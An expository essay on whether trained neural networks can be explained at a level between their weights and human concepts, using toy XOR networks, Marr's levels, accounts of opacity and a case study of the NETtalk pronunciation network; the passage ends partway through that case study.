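# Can deep neural networks be explained at a level between their mathematics and human concepts?

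## What is known about a trained network, and what may be missing

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small, connected arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on the numbers attached to the connections. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them example by example until the network does its task well. A network is deep when it has several layers of units between input and output. Deep networks recognise objects in photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and play chess, and the language models behind chatbots write prose and code.

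Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every number in it, and even people without a copy can describe roughly what it does, such as take in a photograph and output the word "cat". Many researchers think that a more useful explanation than a list of several billion multiplications is still missing for how the network gets from the photograph to the word. Some scholars reply that nothing is missing. The dispute is easier to follow with a network small enough to work through by hand.

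### Weights, layers and training

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a fixed amount b, and puts the total through some simple function f:

`output = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)`

Each connection between units has a weight, which sets how much the first unit's output counts towards the second unit's input. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and those between the input and the output are called hidden units. For a given input, the values of all the units in a layer form a list called the layer's activation vector, which can also be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activation vectors change with each input.

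Training starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error as a single number L, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

`w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w`

Here η is a small step size, and the method is called gradient descent. The computer repeats this for one example after another, for a very long time. A typical network has millions of weights and the largest have trillions (Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*), far too many for anyone to watch the adjustments as they happen.

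In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges points out that people wrote the code that lays out the weights, the code for gradient descent and the training objective, and can read all of it, but nobody wrote what the weights contain after training. Gyges grants that calling the result "just statistics" is accurate, but argues that it tells us little.

A language model takes text as input. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model's basic training task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Each token starts as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through the layers in turn. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. Part of each layer consists of ordinary hidden units, which process each token's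 vector separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds a weighted mix of information from them. In "Anna lost her keys because she", attention can add information about "Anna" to the vector for "she". The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

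All of this is still weighted sums and simple functions, only a great many of them.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

Take a task with two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). The output should be on when exactly one input is on. Let step(z) be 1 if z is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Network A does the task with two hidden units:

```
h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
y  = step(h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5)
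```

Network B has the same layout and different numbers:

```
h1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
h2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)
y  = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)
```

(These weights are hand-picked. Gradient descent could not find them with this function, because a step is flat almost everywhere and gives the method no slope to follow. Networks that people train use smoother functions.)

With both inputs on, the arithmetic in A runs as follows. The first hidden unit gets 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and switches on. The second gets 0.5 and switches on too. The output unit gets 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5 and stays off. The full table for both networks:

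| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical, but the hidden columns differ. In A, the first hidden unit is on when at least one input is on, and the second is on when both are. The output unit is on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off, so A computes "at least one, but not both". In B, one hidden unit is on when only the first input is on, and the other when only the second input is on. Either hidden unit is enough to turn the output on. Using the explanation of A for B would predict every output correctly but misdescribe how B computes it.

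A person can know three different things about network A. Someone who can carry out the sums above without knowing what they are for has a numerical understanding. Someone who knows only that the output is on when exactly one input is on has a superficial understanding and cannot tell A from B. The third, "at least one, but not both", is a middle-level account. It describes how the network gets from input to output, and is shorter than the network's weights but more informative than its input-output labels. It depends on a semantic interpretation of the hidden units, that is, on saying what their states stand for.

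A good account of this kind should be shorter than the weights (brevity) and predict correctly on new inputs (prediction). Changing a part of the network that it names should have the effect it describes (intervention), and a person should be able to understand and use it (intelligibility). The toy case doesn't help with judging brevity, since each network has only nine numbers.

Unlike the superficial description, the middle-level accounts let us predict what each network will do with inputs that are not in the table. A adds its inputs and checks that the total is neither too small nor too large, while B subtracts each input from the other. Suppose, for example, that both inputs are 0.6. A's total is 1.2, which lies between its two thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, so its output is on. B's differences are both zero, so its output is off. The networks give different outputs here, even though they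 behave the same on every listed case.

An intervention also distinguishes the two networks. If the second hidden unit is held at 0 for every input, Network A loses its "both" signal, so its output wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. Network B loses its "only the second" signal, so its output wrongly stays off when only the second input is on.

### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for all this comes from the study of the brain. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on sight, argued in *Vision* (1982) that any machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The first level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow are the rules of addition (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and a refund cancels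 a purchase). The second level is the procedure. The register represents prices in decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first, and carries. The third level is the material, which is wires and transistors in the register, though a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure.

Marr called the top level "computational", a name that *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, describes as rather confusing. It does sound like a name for the procedure, which Marr placed at the level of representation and algorithm. He placed the material at the level of implementation.

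Networks A and B compute the same thing by different procedures. Marr observed that several procedures can often do the same job, even with a fixed way of writing the numbers, and that different procedures tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, as A and B do on the 0.6 inputs. He and Tomaso Poggio used evidence of this kind, from experiments on human perception, to reject their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but kept their theory of what the brain was computing.

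The top level of a trained network is the part that people chose. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this level and argues that if training rewards a model for predicting text, the model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness should not matter. The paper reports an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Presumably 30 appears more often in writing. This reasoning predicts where errors will occur without examining the inside of the model, but it doesn't explain how the model counts when it counts correctly.

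The bottom level is less mysterious, though it needs careful definition. Chips are the physical material, but the same weights run on many kinds of chip. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* presented an earlier version of the scheme, with four levels, that separated mechanisms from hardware. A network's weights and units would belong with the mechanisms. Ku and colleagues instead treat the weights and units as the implementation. Under either definition, anyone with a copy of the network has all of its weights and units.

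The remaining level, the procedure, is the one in question. With ordinary software, a programmer chose the procedure and can usually say what it was, but gradient descent produces weights without a description of the procedure they carry out. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, pointed out that someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing which algorithm the machine ends up using. He wanted to add learning to the list as a level of its own, and noted that some researchers already regarded it as a sufficient explanation. It may well be sufficient for building things, but knowing the training method would not distinguish A from B, because training on the same four cases from different random starting weights can produce either kind of solution.

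Marr complained that in early artificial intelligence, often the only way to learn whether a program would handle a given case was to run it. Gyges describes language models in much the same way, since nobody can read the training code and work out what poem the model will write.

### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

Researchers who look for the procedure have a small stock of working concepts, and the toy networks illustrate most of them.

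A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of activation vectors rather than as a single unit. In network A, h1 + h2 equals the number of inputs that are on, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four input combinations. Neither hidden unit holds that count alone; it lies along a diagonal between them. A list of parameter values explains so little partly because, as Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the abstract properties that deep networks pick up often do not correspond to individual parameters.

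A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Network A is a single circuit. In a language model, researchers hope to find small circuits within the whole that can be understood on their own.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen property off a network's activation vectors. Suppose a researcher probes the hidden layers of A and B for which of the two inputs is on. The probe succeeds in B but must fail in A, because A's hidden layer produces the same activation vector, (1, 0), for "only the first" and "only the second". A probe that tries to distinguish "both on" from "both off" succeeds in A but must fail in B.

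Zednik describes a real experiment with the same logic, by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema in 2018. Their networks read nested sums such as (5−((2−3)+7)) from left to right and gave the answer. One method is to work out each bracket before using its result. Another is to keep a running total, flipping plus and minus signs as the brackets require. Both give −1, so the answer alone doesn't show which method a network used. Just after reading the 3, however, a network using the first method should be storing −1, from 2 − 3, and one using the second should be storing 6, from 5 − 2 + 3. The probes' readings fitted the running total better, which is evidence about the procedure the networks used.

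A successful probe is not conclusive evidence that the network uses a property in the form the probe finds. In network A, for example, a probe can read the count h1 + h2 off the hidden layer perfectly, but the output unit never forms that sum and works with h1 − 2·h2 instead. Zednik's related reservation is that probes offer no obvious way to change what the network does.

Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they deliberately change an internal value to see how the output changes, as with the second hidden unit above. Zednik's example is a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of networks that generate photorealistic pictures, including pictures of churches. They found groups of units whose activity correlated with the presence of trees. By switching those units off or on, they could control whether trees appeared without reducing the quality of the picture. Zednik would call such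 units feature detectors if they respond reliably to the feature, few other units respond in the same way, and they make a real difference to the output.

Even finding a unit that meets all three conditions may leave most of the procedure unexplained. Marr made this point about brains. He argued that finding a "grandmother cell", which fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, would show that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how a brain could build one out of simpler cells. Neurophysiologists had found hand detectors, cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but this had not enabled anyone to program one.

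Researchers disagree about where such findings belong in Marr's scheme. Zednik counts feature detectors as answers to questions about procedure, Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementation level, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) places what it calls an abstract algorithm at the top level. Part of the reason is that a large network can be usefully described at more than three levels, so "the middle" covers a range of levels.

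### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers call this lack of knowledge opacity, and most of them start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, but Zednik and also Buijsman and Durán apply the definition to machine learning.

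On this definition, a network is opaque only relative to a particular person. Network A is opaque to someone who has seen only its output column, until they work through the hidden units. Probing made the networks that evaluated nested sums less opaque to their makers. People also need to know different things about a network. Zednik imagines a bank that uses a trained network to rate loan applicants. The teller needs to know what to type in, the applicant needs to know which facts about her counted, and the engineer needs to know which internal variables to change if the ratings turn out to be unfair.

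In Humphreys's stronger notion, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. Zednik takes this impossibility to be practical, due to limits on time, money and computing power. If so, better methods can reduce the opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the emphasis on the person and argues that some opacity in computer simulation and machine learning does not come from anyone's limitations.

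Whether a network is opaque to someone depends on which of its elements are "epistemically relevant". Humphreys leaves that phrase open, saying only that it depends on the kind of process. He does quote the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that if a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape", with no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Zednik proposes that an element is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain some later step or the output. Individual weights might qualify for a few engineers and a very small network. Zednik thinks that they are the wrong kind of element for nearly everyone else, and for any network of interesting size, and that a person could have a record of every weight and still find the network opaque.

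## Is anything missing? The positions and their arguments

AI3SD's recorded talk *Interpreting opacity* starts from the puzzle that people can know everything that goes on inside a network and still call it opaque. The puzzle arises partly because people use "opaque" for several different gaps in what they know.

### Several kinds of opacity

Someone who asks why a network called a photograph a cat may want to know how the trained network gets from the photograph to the label, or how millions of earlier photographs gave the network its weights. Some philosophers call a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why an input leads to an output, and training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to the weights. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in either way, by pointing to a shadow on the X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

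To find out which property of deep networks makes them opaque, we can start with a model that everyone finds easy, add one property at a time, and see whether people can still follow it. The easy model could be a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, or a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines a few probabilities, such as how often the word "awful" appears in bad reviews. Nonlinearity can't be the cause, though people often blame it, because decision trees are nonlinear too and people can easily follow a small one. Continuous values can't be the cause either, since naive Bayes has them. Hidden variables seem harmless in small numbers. A model that multiplies volume by density and works with the result has a hidden variable, mass, but is no harder to follow.

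Size can make a model hard to understand. Nobody can grasp a whole decision tree with a million questions, even though each question is as easy as in a small tree, unless there is a known way to describe the tree more briefly. If all the questions followed one pattern, a single sentence could describe them. But size alone doesn't produce training opacity, because anyone could recalculate each probability in a huge naive Bayes classifier by counting from the data.

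Training opacity comes from learning in small steps whose order matters. Even a network with only two weights may have been trained on a million examples, each of which adjusted the weights left by the previous one. Unless somebody recorded the order, nobody can reconstruct how the weights reached their final values. Some step-by-step methods avoid this problem because they provably reach the same result in any order. Conversely, an untrained network's random starting weights could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, equal those of a trained network. The untrained network would have no training history but would be exactly as hard to follow as the trained one.

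In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, had lacked structural transparency. They ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Cosmic rays that flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope are a problem for run transparency, since reading the code would not reveal the flipped bits.

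Creel thinks deep networks lack functional transparency. An observer could trace thousands of units responding to a new image without learning why the network classified it correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Humphreys thought that breaking a process down into steps would reveal its algorithm. Creel disagrees, arguing that one form of transparency never guarantees another.

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, criticise such schemes for serving computer scientists and neglecting other users. They call a system access-opaque to a person who cannot access or understand the elements that explain its behaviour. The reason may be a company's secrecy, the person's lack of training or the system's complexity. Link opacity affects scientists who use a system to study something else. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease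 may find a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, since neither helps explain the mechanism. Some human vision researchers, by contrast, find deep networks more transparent than rule-based programs because the networks work a little more like a brain.

The remaining kind of opacity Facchini and Termine describe is semantic opacity, where a person cannot attach a meaning to the information a system has stored or to the steps it takes in using it. In the textbook equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for friction and another for the speed of the bouncing. But nobody decides beforehand what a number inside a neural network stands for. Training sets the number to a value that lowers the error.

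Knowing how a network learned is different from knowing what it learned. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues trained deep networks and older kinds of program to pick out interesting events among simulated particle collisions. The older programs did much better when they also received quantities that physicists calculate from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. The deep networks beat them on the raw measurements alone and gained only a little from the extra quantities. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep networks had discovered that information by themselves. Someone could understand gradient descent completely and still not know that the networks had done this.

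A middle-level account would fill some of these gaps and leave others open.

| What a person may lack | Would a middle-level account supply it? |
|---|---|
| Why an input leads to an output (inference opacity) | Yes |
| How the data led to the weights (training opacity) | No. The account of network A is the same however A got its weights |
| What the network learned | Yes, as far as the network uses it |
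| Which algorithm the network carries out (functional transparency) | Yes |
| How the code carries it out (structural transparency) | In part, if the account matches steps to units |
| What happened on one machine on one occasion (run transparency) | No |
| What the internal states and steps mean (semantic opacity) | Yes |
| The elements that explain the system's behaviour (access opacity) | Only where complexity is the obstacle, and not secrecy |
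| How the disease or particle under study works (link opacity) | Not by itself. The network may rely on correlations that are no part of the mechanism |

### The case that nothing is missing

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the claim that nobody knows how these systems work. They argue that people know the mechanism because they designed and built the networks, and that people also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function a network is trained to approximate. "Mysterianism" is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues think that applying this idea to an engineered machine is inappropriate at best, and that it serves to sell artificial intelligence by mystifying it.

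They also respond to the objection that nobody can predict what a chatbot will write. Experts understand pendulums and databases, they argue, even though these also behave in ways that people cannot predict or control. This seems right. A physicist who has written down the equations of a chaotic pendulum may fail to predict where it will be in a minute, but we would still say she understands pendulums.

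Defenders of this position also point out that a single unit with a smooth on-off function computes the same formula as logistic regression, a statistical method that experts understand well. They argue that experts who understand one such unit should also understand a thousand.

The toy networks of the previous section supply an answer. No single unit of this kind can do the task that A and B do. Suppose one could, with weights w1 and w2 and fixed amount b. The four cases would require:

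```
both inputs off, output off:     b ≤ 0
only the first on, output on:    w1 + b > 0
only the second on, output on:   w2 + b > 0
both inputs on, output off:      w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0
```

Adding the two middle lines gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than −b. But −b is at least zero, which contradicts the last line. The ability therefore depends on how several units are combined. Knowing how each unit works also isn't enough to tell whether a network resembles A or B, because both are made of the same kind of unit.

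A large enough network can approximate practically any function, and a network that runs repeatedly on its own output can in principle carry out any algorithm. We don't know whether training ever produces more than a small share of these algorithms.

In Marr's terms, Guest and colleagues list the bottom level (the mechanism) and the top level (the role and the target function) but leave out the middle level (the procedure). Knowing the procedure has practical uses. Someone who learns that a chess program searches only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes effect on the fourth. Knowing that the program plays chess does not help, and reading its machine code helps only if the reader can work out the search depth from it.

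A fallback position is that the unknown part is data, because the network is like a database whose contents people don't fully know. But a language model is far smaller than the text it learned from, so training must have compressed that text, and the same data can be compressed in many ways. One chess network might reduce a position to a total of points for each piece, while another might work out the likely exchanges. Finding out which kind of compression a network uses therefore means finding out something about its procedure.

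Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means, as Guest and colleagues suspect when they complain that it isn't a technical term here. If it means knowing the mechanism and the role, experts have it. But A and B differ in substance, because nothing on Guest and colleagues' list determines what a given network will do when both inputs are 0.6.

### Looking for mechanisms

Zednik proposes filling the gap with explanations modeled on those in biology. A biologist explains the heart by finding its parts, what each part does and how they work together. Creel points out that several leading theories of scientific explanation require this kind of account, so access to inputs and outputs alone cannot satisfy them. Neural networks are convenient to study this way because an experimenter can record every unit, change any one of them and rerun the same input as often as she likes, none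 of which is possible with a living brain.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner defend neuroscientists who use deep networks as models of the brain against the charge that they are replacing one black box with another. They grant that the networks are difficult to understand, but deny that better prediction must mean less understanding. Anyone who looks for mechanisms has reason to hope they are right, because if prediction and understanding were fundamentally in conflict, the networks most worth explaining would also be the hardest to explain.

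A serious worry about this programme is that a trained network may not have parts with separate jobs. Creel describes a similar problem in climate models, where programmers add "kludges", patches that make the model run but have no basis in theory. Nobody can say that a kludge improves the treatment of raindrops, for example. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the error, tidy or not, so a network might consist entirely of kludges. In the worst case, it would be the kind of system Marr described, in which many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description".

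Even where parts exist, comparing them across networks takes work. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, and if their connections move with them, the network does the same thing in every one. Finding out how tidy trained networks are requires examining some of them, because arguments of principle can't settle the question.

### If no short account exists

Most things have no short description. There are 2^N files of N bits, but fewer than 2^(N−10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in a thousand has such a description. This is a reason not to assume that a network has a short middle-level account. It doesn't rule one out, because trained weights are not a random file and the account only has to describe a procedure, without reproducing every weight.

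A better reason for doubt is that the world is complicated. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object has to contain information about what they all look like, which is more than a paragraph could hold. But the code that sets up and trains the network may fill only a page or two. For this reason, someone may give up on explaining the finished network and explain its training instead, by citing the layout of the layers, the measure of error, the data and the learning rule.

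That kind of explanation works well for what many networks have in common, as in Ku and colleagues' prediction about counting letters. It works badly for individual networks, because the same training recipe can produce A or B. Adding the full training history could make the explanation specific to one network, but a million weights that change at each of a million steps make a trillion changes, far more than the million weights the history was supposed to explain.

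An account of a network's procedure need not include all the information the network stores about a thousand kinds of object. A dictionary has many entries, but explaining how to look up a word takes only a sentence. A network might likewise combine a large store of detail with a short method for using it. Whether real networks do this is an empirical question.

Other doubters prefer to work from the top down. Without first explaining individual units, they look for patterns of activity across a whole layer that go with something of interest, such as whether a statement is true, and try to steer the network's behaviour through them. Weather forecasters similarly talk about fronts rather than molecules. But a pattern can be easy to read and have no role in the procedure, like the count in network A's hidden layer. Researchers who work from the top down therefore still need interventions, and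 mostly differ in where they begin the search.

### A statistical middle level

Physicists can explain why a gas pushes harder on its container when it gets hotter without following individual molecules. Knowing how one molecule moves was not enough. They needed statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles, to connect molecules with temperature. Perhaps neural networks need a similar theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, called the matrices of weights in neural networks opaque. *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, an online post, replies by pointing to a book on the theory of deep learning by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin.

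The book's theory concerns an ensemble, that is, all the networks that a designer could get by drawing weights at random according to a fixed rule. A simple calculation gives the flavour. Take a unit that receives n values h1 to hn, and draw its weights independently, with average zero and variance C/n. The weighted sum z then has an average of zero and this variance:

`variance of z = C · (h1² + … + hn²) / n`

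Only C and the average squared size of the incoming values matter, not the individual weights, much as the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules. If the units pass their sums on unchanged, each layer multiplies the average squared size by about C. Over 50 layers, it grows about 117-fold if C = 1.1, shrinks to about half a percent of its original value if C = 0.9, and stays steady if C = 1. If the units instead replace negative sums with zero, as is common, C = 2 keeps it steady.

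This statistical theory is an explanation at a level between single weights and human purposes. It is short, makes correct predictions, and is useful to designers. But it describes only what is typical of an ensemble of networks. Temperature summarises a gas well because nobody cares where each molecule is, whereas the arrangement of a trained network's weights determines whether it recognises cats or tumours. Two networks can share every statistic of this kind and still carry out different procedures. The theory can therefore explain why deep networks are trainable without explaining how a particular network identified a cat in a photograph.

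### Procedures foreign to human thought

Networks may work in ways that no human concept fits, which is a more radical doubt than whether a middle-level account exists or where to look for it. Creel quotes Jenna Burrell, who traced the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Training rewards low error, whether or not the network divides the world up as people do. Changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a network misidentify what it shows, which is evidence of a mismatch because the network must be responding to something people do not see.

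Some middle-level accounts have correctly translated what networks do into human terms, so the doubt does not hold in general. Chang and colleagues (2018), again working with simulated particle collisions, trained networks to detect signs of a hypothetical new particle. They then removed one physical quantity at a time, by reweighting the data so that every value of that quantity was equally common, and checked how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing information about its mass left the networks unable to detect it. For another version, the networks kept some of their ability until Chang and colleagues also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly out of the collision, after which they were guessing. The information the networks had been using amounted to two quantities that physicists already had names for.

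The physicists had an advantage because they had built the simulation and had a good idea of which quantities to try. A network that picked up signs of an unexpected phenomenon might rely on a quantity that nobody has thought of. Even such a quantity may be foreign to human thought only until people develop a concept for it. Michael Faraday introduced lines of magnetic force to make sense of his experiments, and the idea took about two decades to mature.

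We should also be careful about the standard we hold explanations of neural networks to. A doctor may not know what swayed her towards a diagnosis, and her report of her reasons may be wrong, but people don't usually conclude from this that physiology or psychology is hopeless.

### Explanations that are not quite true

Scientists often learn from models they know are false. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregated cities with two kinds of counters on a chequerboard, where each counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Although real people are not counters, the model showed that mild preferences about neighbours can be enough to produce strong segregation. Perhaps an explanation of a neural network can likewise leave things out, or even get some things wrong, and still help us understand the network.

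LIME, a popular tool that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, takes a similar approach. It explains a single decision by trying similar inputs, measuring how the output changes and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. Creel describes its use in medicine, where doctors distrust a program that names a disease without giving reasons. LIME can list the few symptoms that most influenced a particular diagnosis.

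The toy task shows how far such an explanation reaches. Suppose that only the first input is on, so the output is 1. Changing either input turns the output off, and a simple formula fits all three of these cases exactly:

`y ≈ x1 − x2`

The first input therefore counted in favour, and the second would have counted against. That is true and useful for someone who wants to know what would have changed this particular decision. However, when only the second input is on, the formula gives −1 and the networks give 1. If we instead fit one weighted sum to all four cases, we get a constant 0.5, as though neither input mattered. The method also cannot distinguish A from B on these four cases, because it uses only inputs and outputs.

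Zednik's loan applicant may need only the local formula, but an engineer repairing the network needs something else. Despite its falsehoods, Schelling's chequerboard, unlike LIME, contains a process that could also be at work in real cities, neighbours reacting to neighbours. A simplified account of a network can leave out details, but it counts as a middle-level account only if the process it describes is at work in the network.

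### What an explanation has to do

The four tests introduced in the previous section come from these disputes. The test of brevity comes from the argument about size. If a network is too big for people to follow, an account of it has to be much shorter than its weights to help. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 weights from a network with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000, too many for anyone to take in. For large networks, a short account of a single part is useful if it is clear which part it covers.

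An account passes the prediction test if it correctly predicts the network's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. Guest and colleagues' pendulum example shows why the test should not demand too much. An account of how a language model adds numbers need not predict the model's poetry, and it may even leave some errors in addition unexplained. But researchers should be able to say in advance which cases it covers, since otherwise they could excuse any failure afterwards. The formula x1 − x2 passes as an account of inputs near one particular input, but not as a general account.

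Those who look for mechanisms insist on intervention because a count can be readable in a network that doesn't use it, as in network A. In Facchini and Termine's terms, someone who has only watched a system can answer "what if I see x?" but must know what causes what to answer "what if I do x?" To pass, an account must identify a part of the network and correctly describe the effect of changing it. A change that makes the whole network fail is poor evidence, because damage to almost any important part would do the same. Switching off network A's second hidden unit is better evidence, because the network then fails only on the case the account predicts.

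Intelligibility, like opacity in Humphreys's definition, depends on the person. The philosopher John Zerilli separates models that a person can take in all at once from those that she can only inspect piece by piece, and it would be unreasonable to expect a large network to be the first kind. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist whom Creel discusses, suggests that a person should be able to work through a model's calculation in reasonable time. Similarly, someone with suitable training should be able to use a middle-level account to work out what a network will do without running the network. An account can meet this standard even if the person must first learn a new concept.

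Brevity and prediction pull against each other, because a shorter account usually has to ignore more of what the network does. We can write the choice as a sum to make as small as possible:

`cost = mismatch with the network + λ · length of the account`

λ sets how much accuracy a person will give up for a shorter account, and the network does not determine its value. A hospital checking a diagnostic system has reason to choose a small λ, while a student who wants the general idea can choose a large one. There is therefore no natural threshold for an acceptable account, and two people can accept different accounts of the same network without either being mistaken. It is harder to say whether two conflicting accounts can also pass all four tests equally well, and mathematicians have given some uncomfortable answers to that question.

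## A 1980s network that learned to read aloud

English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have", and the sound of "read" depends on its tense. Commercial reading machines of the 1980s handled this with hand-written rules and a long table of exceptions. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a network that learned many of the rules and exceptions from examples. They then looked inside the network to find out how it had organised what it learned.

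### The task and the network

Text passes through a window seven letters wide, and NETtalk outputs the sound of the letter in the middle. The other six letters only supply context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most output units represent how a speaker makes the sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. The rest encode stress and syllable boundaries. The program compares the output with the code for each phoneme (a basic speech sound of English) and picks the closest match.

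Counting one weight per connection, plus one fixed amount b for each of the 309 units, gives the size of the network:

`203·80 + 80·26 + 309 = 18,629`

Early in training, NETtalk's output sounded like babbling because it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. After ten passes through a transcript of a first-grader's speech, its output was understandable. After fifty passes, it got 95% of the phonemes right, and it scored 78% on 439 new words from the same child. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the thousand most common English words, then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words before any further training.

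Without hidden units, the network's score on the thousand common words levelled off at 82%. Much of English pronunciation can therefore be predicted by adding up evidence from individual letters, and the hidden units help in cases where the combination of letters matters.

NETtalk could not have memorised the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that random errors of about 0.25 per weight did little harm, so four bits are enough to store each weight. The whole network therefore needs about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary needs nearly two million. The network must have found regularities, but this calculation doesn't show which ones.

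### Vowels and consonants

For any given input, about a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active. One unit responded only to vowels, and a few others had equally clear functions. But most were involved in several regularities at once, so examining the units one by one was not very informative.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg turned to whole activation vectors. They listed 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and averaged the hidden activation vectors over all the cases of each. This gave 79 points in a space of 80 dimensions. The distance between two points a and b is the ordinary one, extended to more dimensions:

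`d(a, b) = √((a1 − b1)² + (a2 − b2)² + … + (a80 − b80)²)`

The next step, cluster analysis, starts with each point in its own group. The computer joins the two closest groups and repeats this until one group is left. It measures the distance between two groups as the distance between the two points, one from each group, that are furthest apart. The joins form a tree.

At the top of NETtalk's tree, vowels and consonants were completely separate. Below that, vowels grouped mainly by letter, and consonants more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights had nothing in common, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, yet the three trees differed only in details.

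Nobody gave NETtalk a label for "vowel", but its output code came close to supplying one. The code includes features for vowel height, which apply to nearly all vowels and hardly any consonants, so training pushed the network towards the distinction. A follow-up study, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removes much of the worry that the division came from the output code. It reports the same division, and an arrangement of vowels by height and place in the mouth, in a network whose phoneme codes contained no such features. The explanation was English spelling. The letters that spell a vowel already carry much of the information about where in the mouth people make it, and some about its height. NETtalk had learned this pattern before the researchers noticed it.

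It's still not obvious that "vowel" is the right name for the group. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that a set of examples doesn't settle what a concept means. Where we see a plane, an image classifier may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. NETtalk's groups could reflect vowel sounds or just the letters that usually spell them. The second reading is hard to dismiss because the vowels sub-divide by letter. The letter "y" would be a good test case, since it can spell either a vowel or a consonant sound.

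### How good an account is it?

The tree could be treated as a middle-level account in which the hidden layer separates vowels from consonants, then arranges vowels mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. This account is far shorter than a list of the network's 18,629 weights, so it easily passes the test of brevity.

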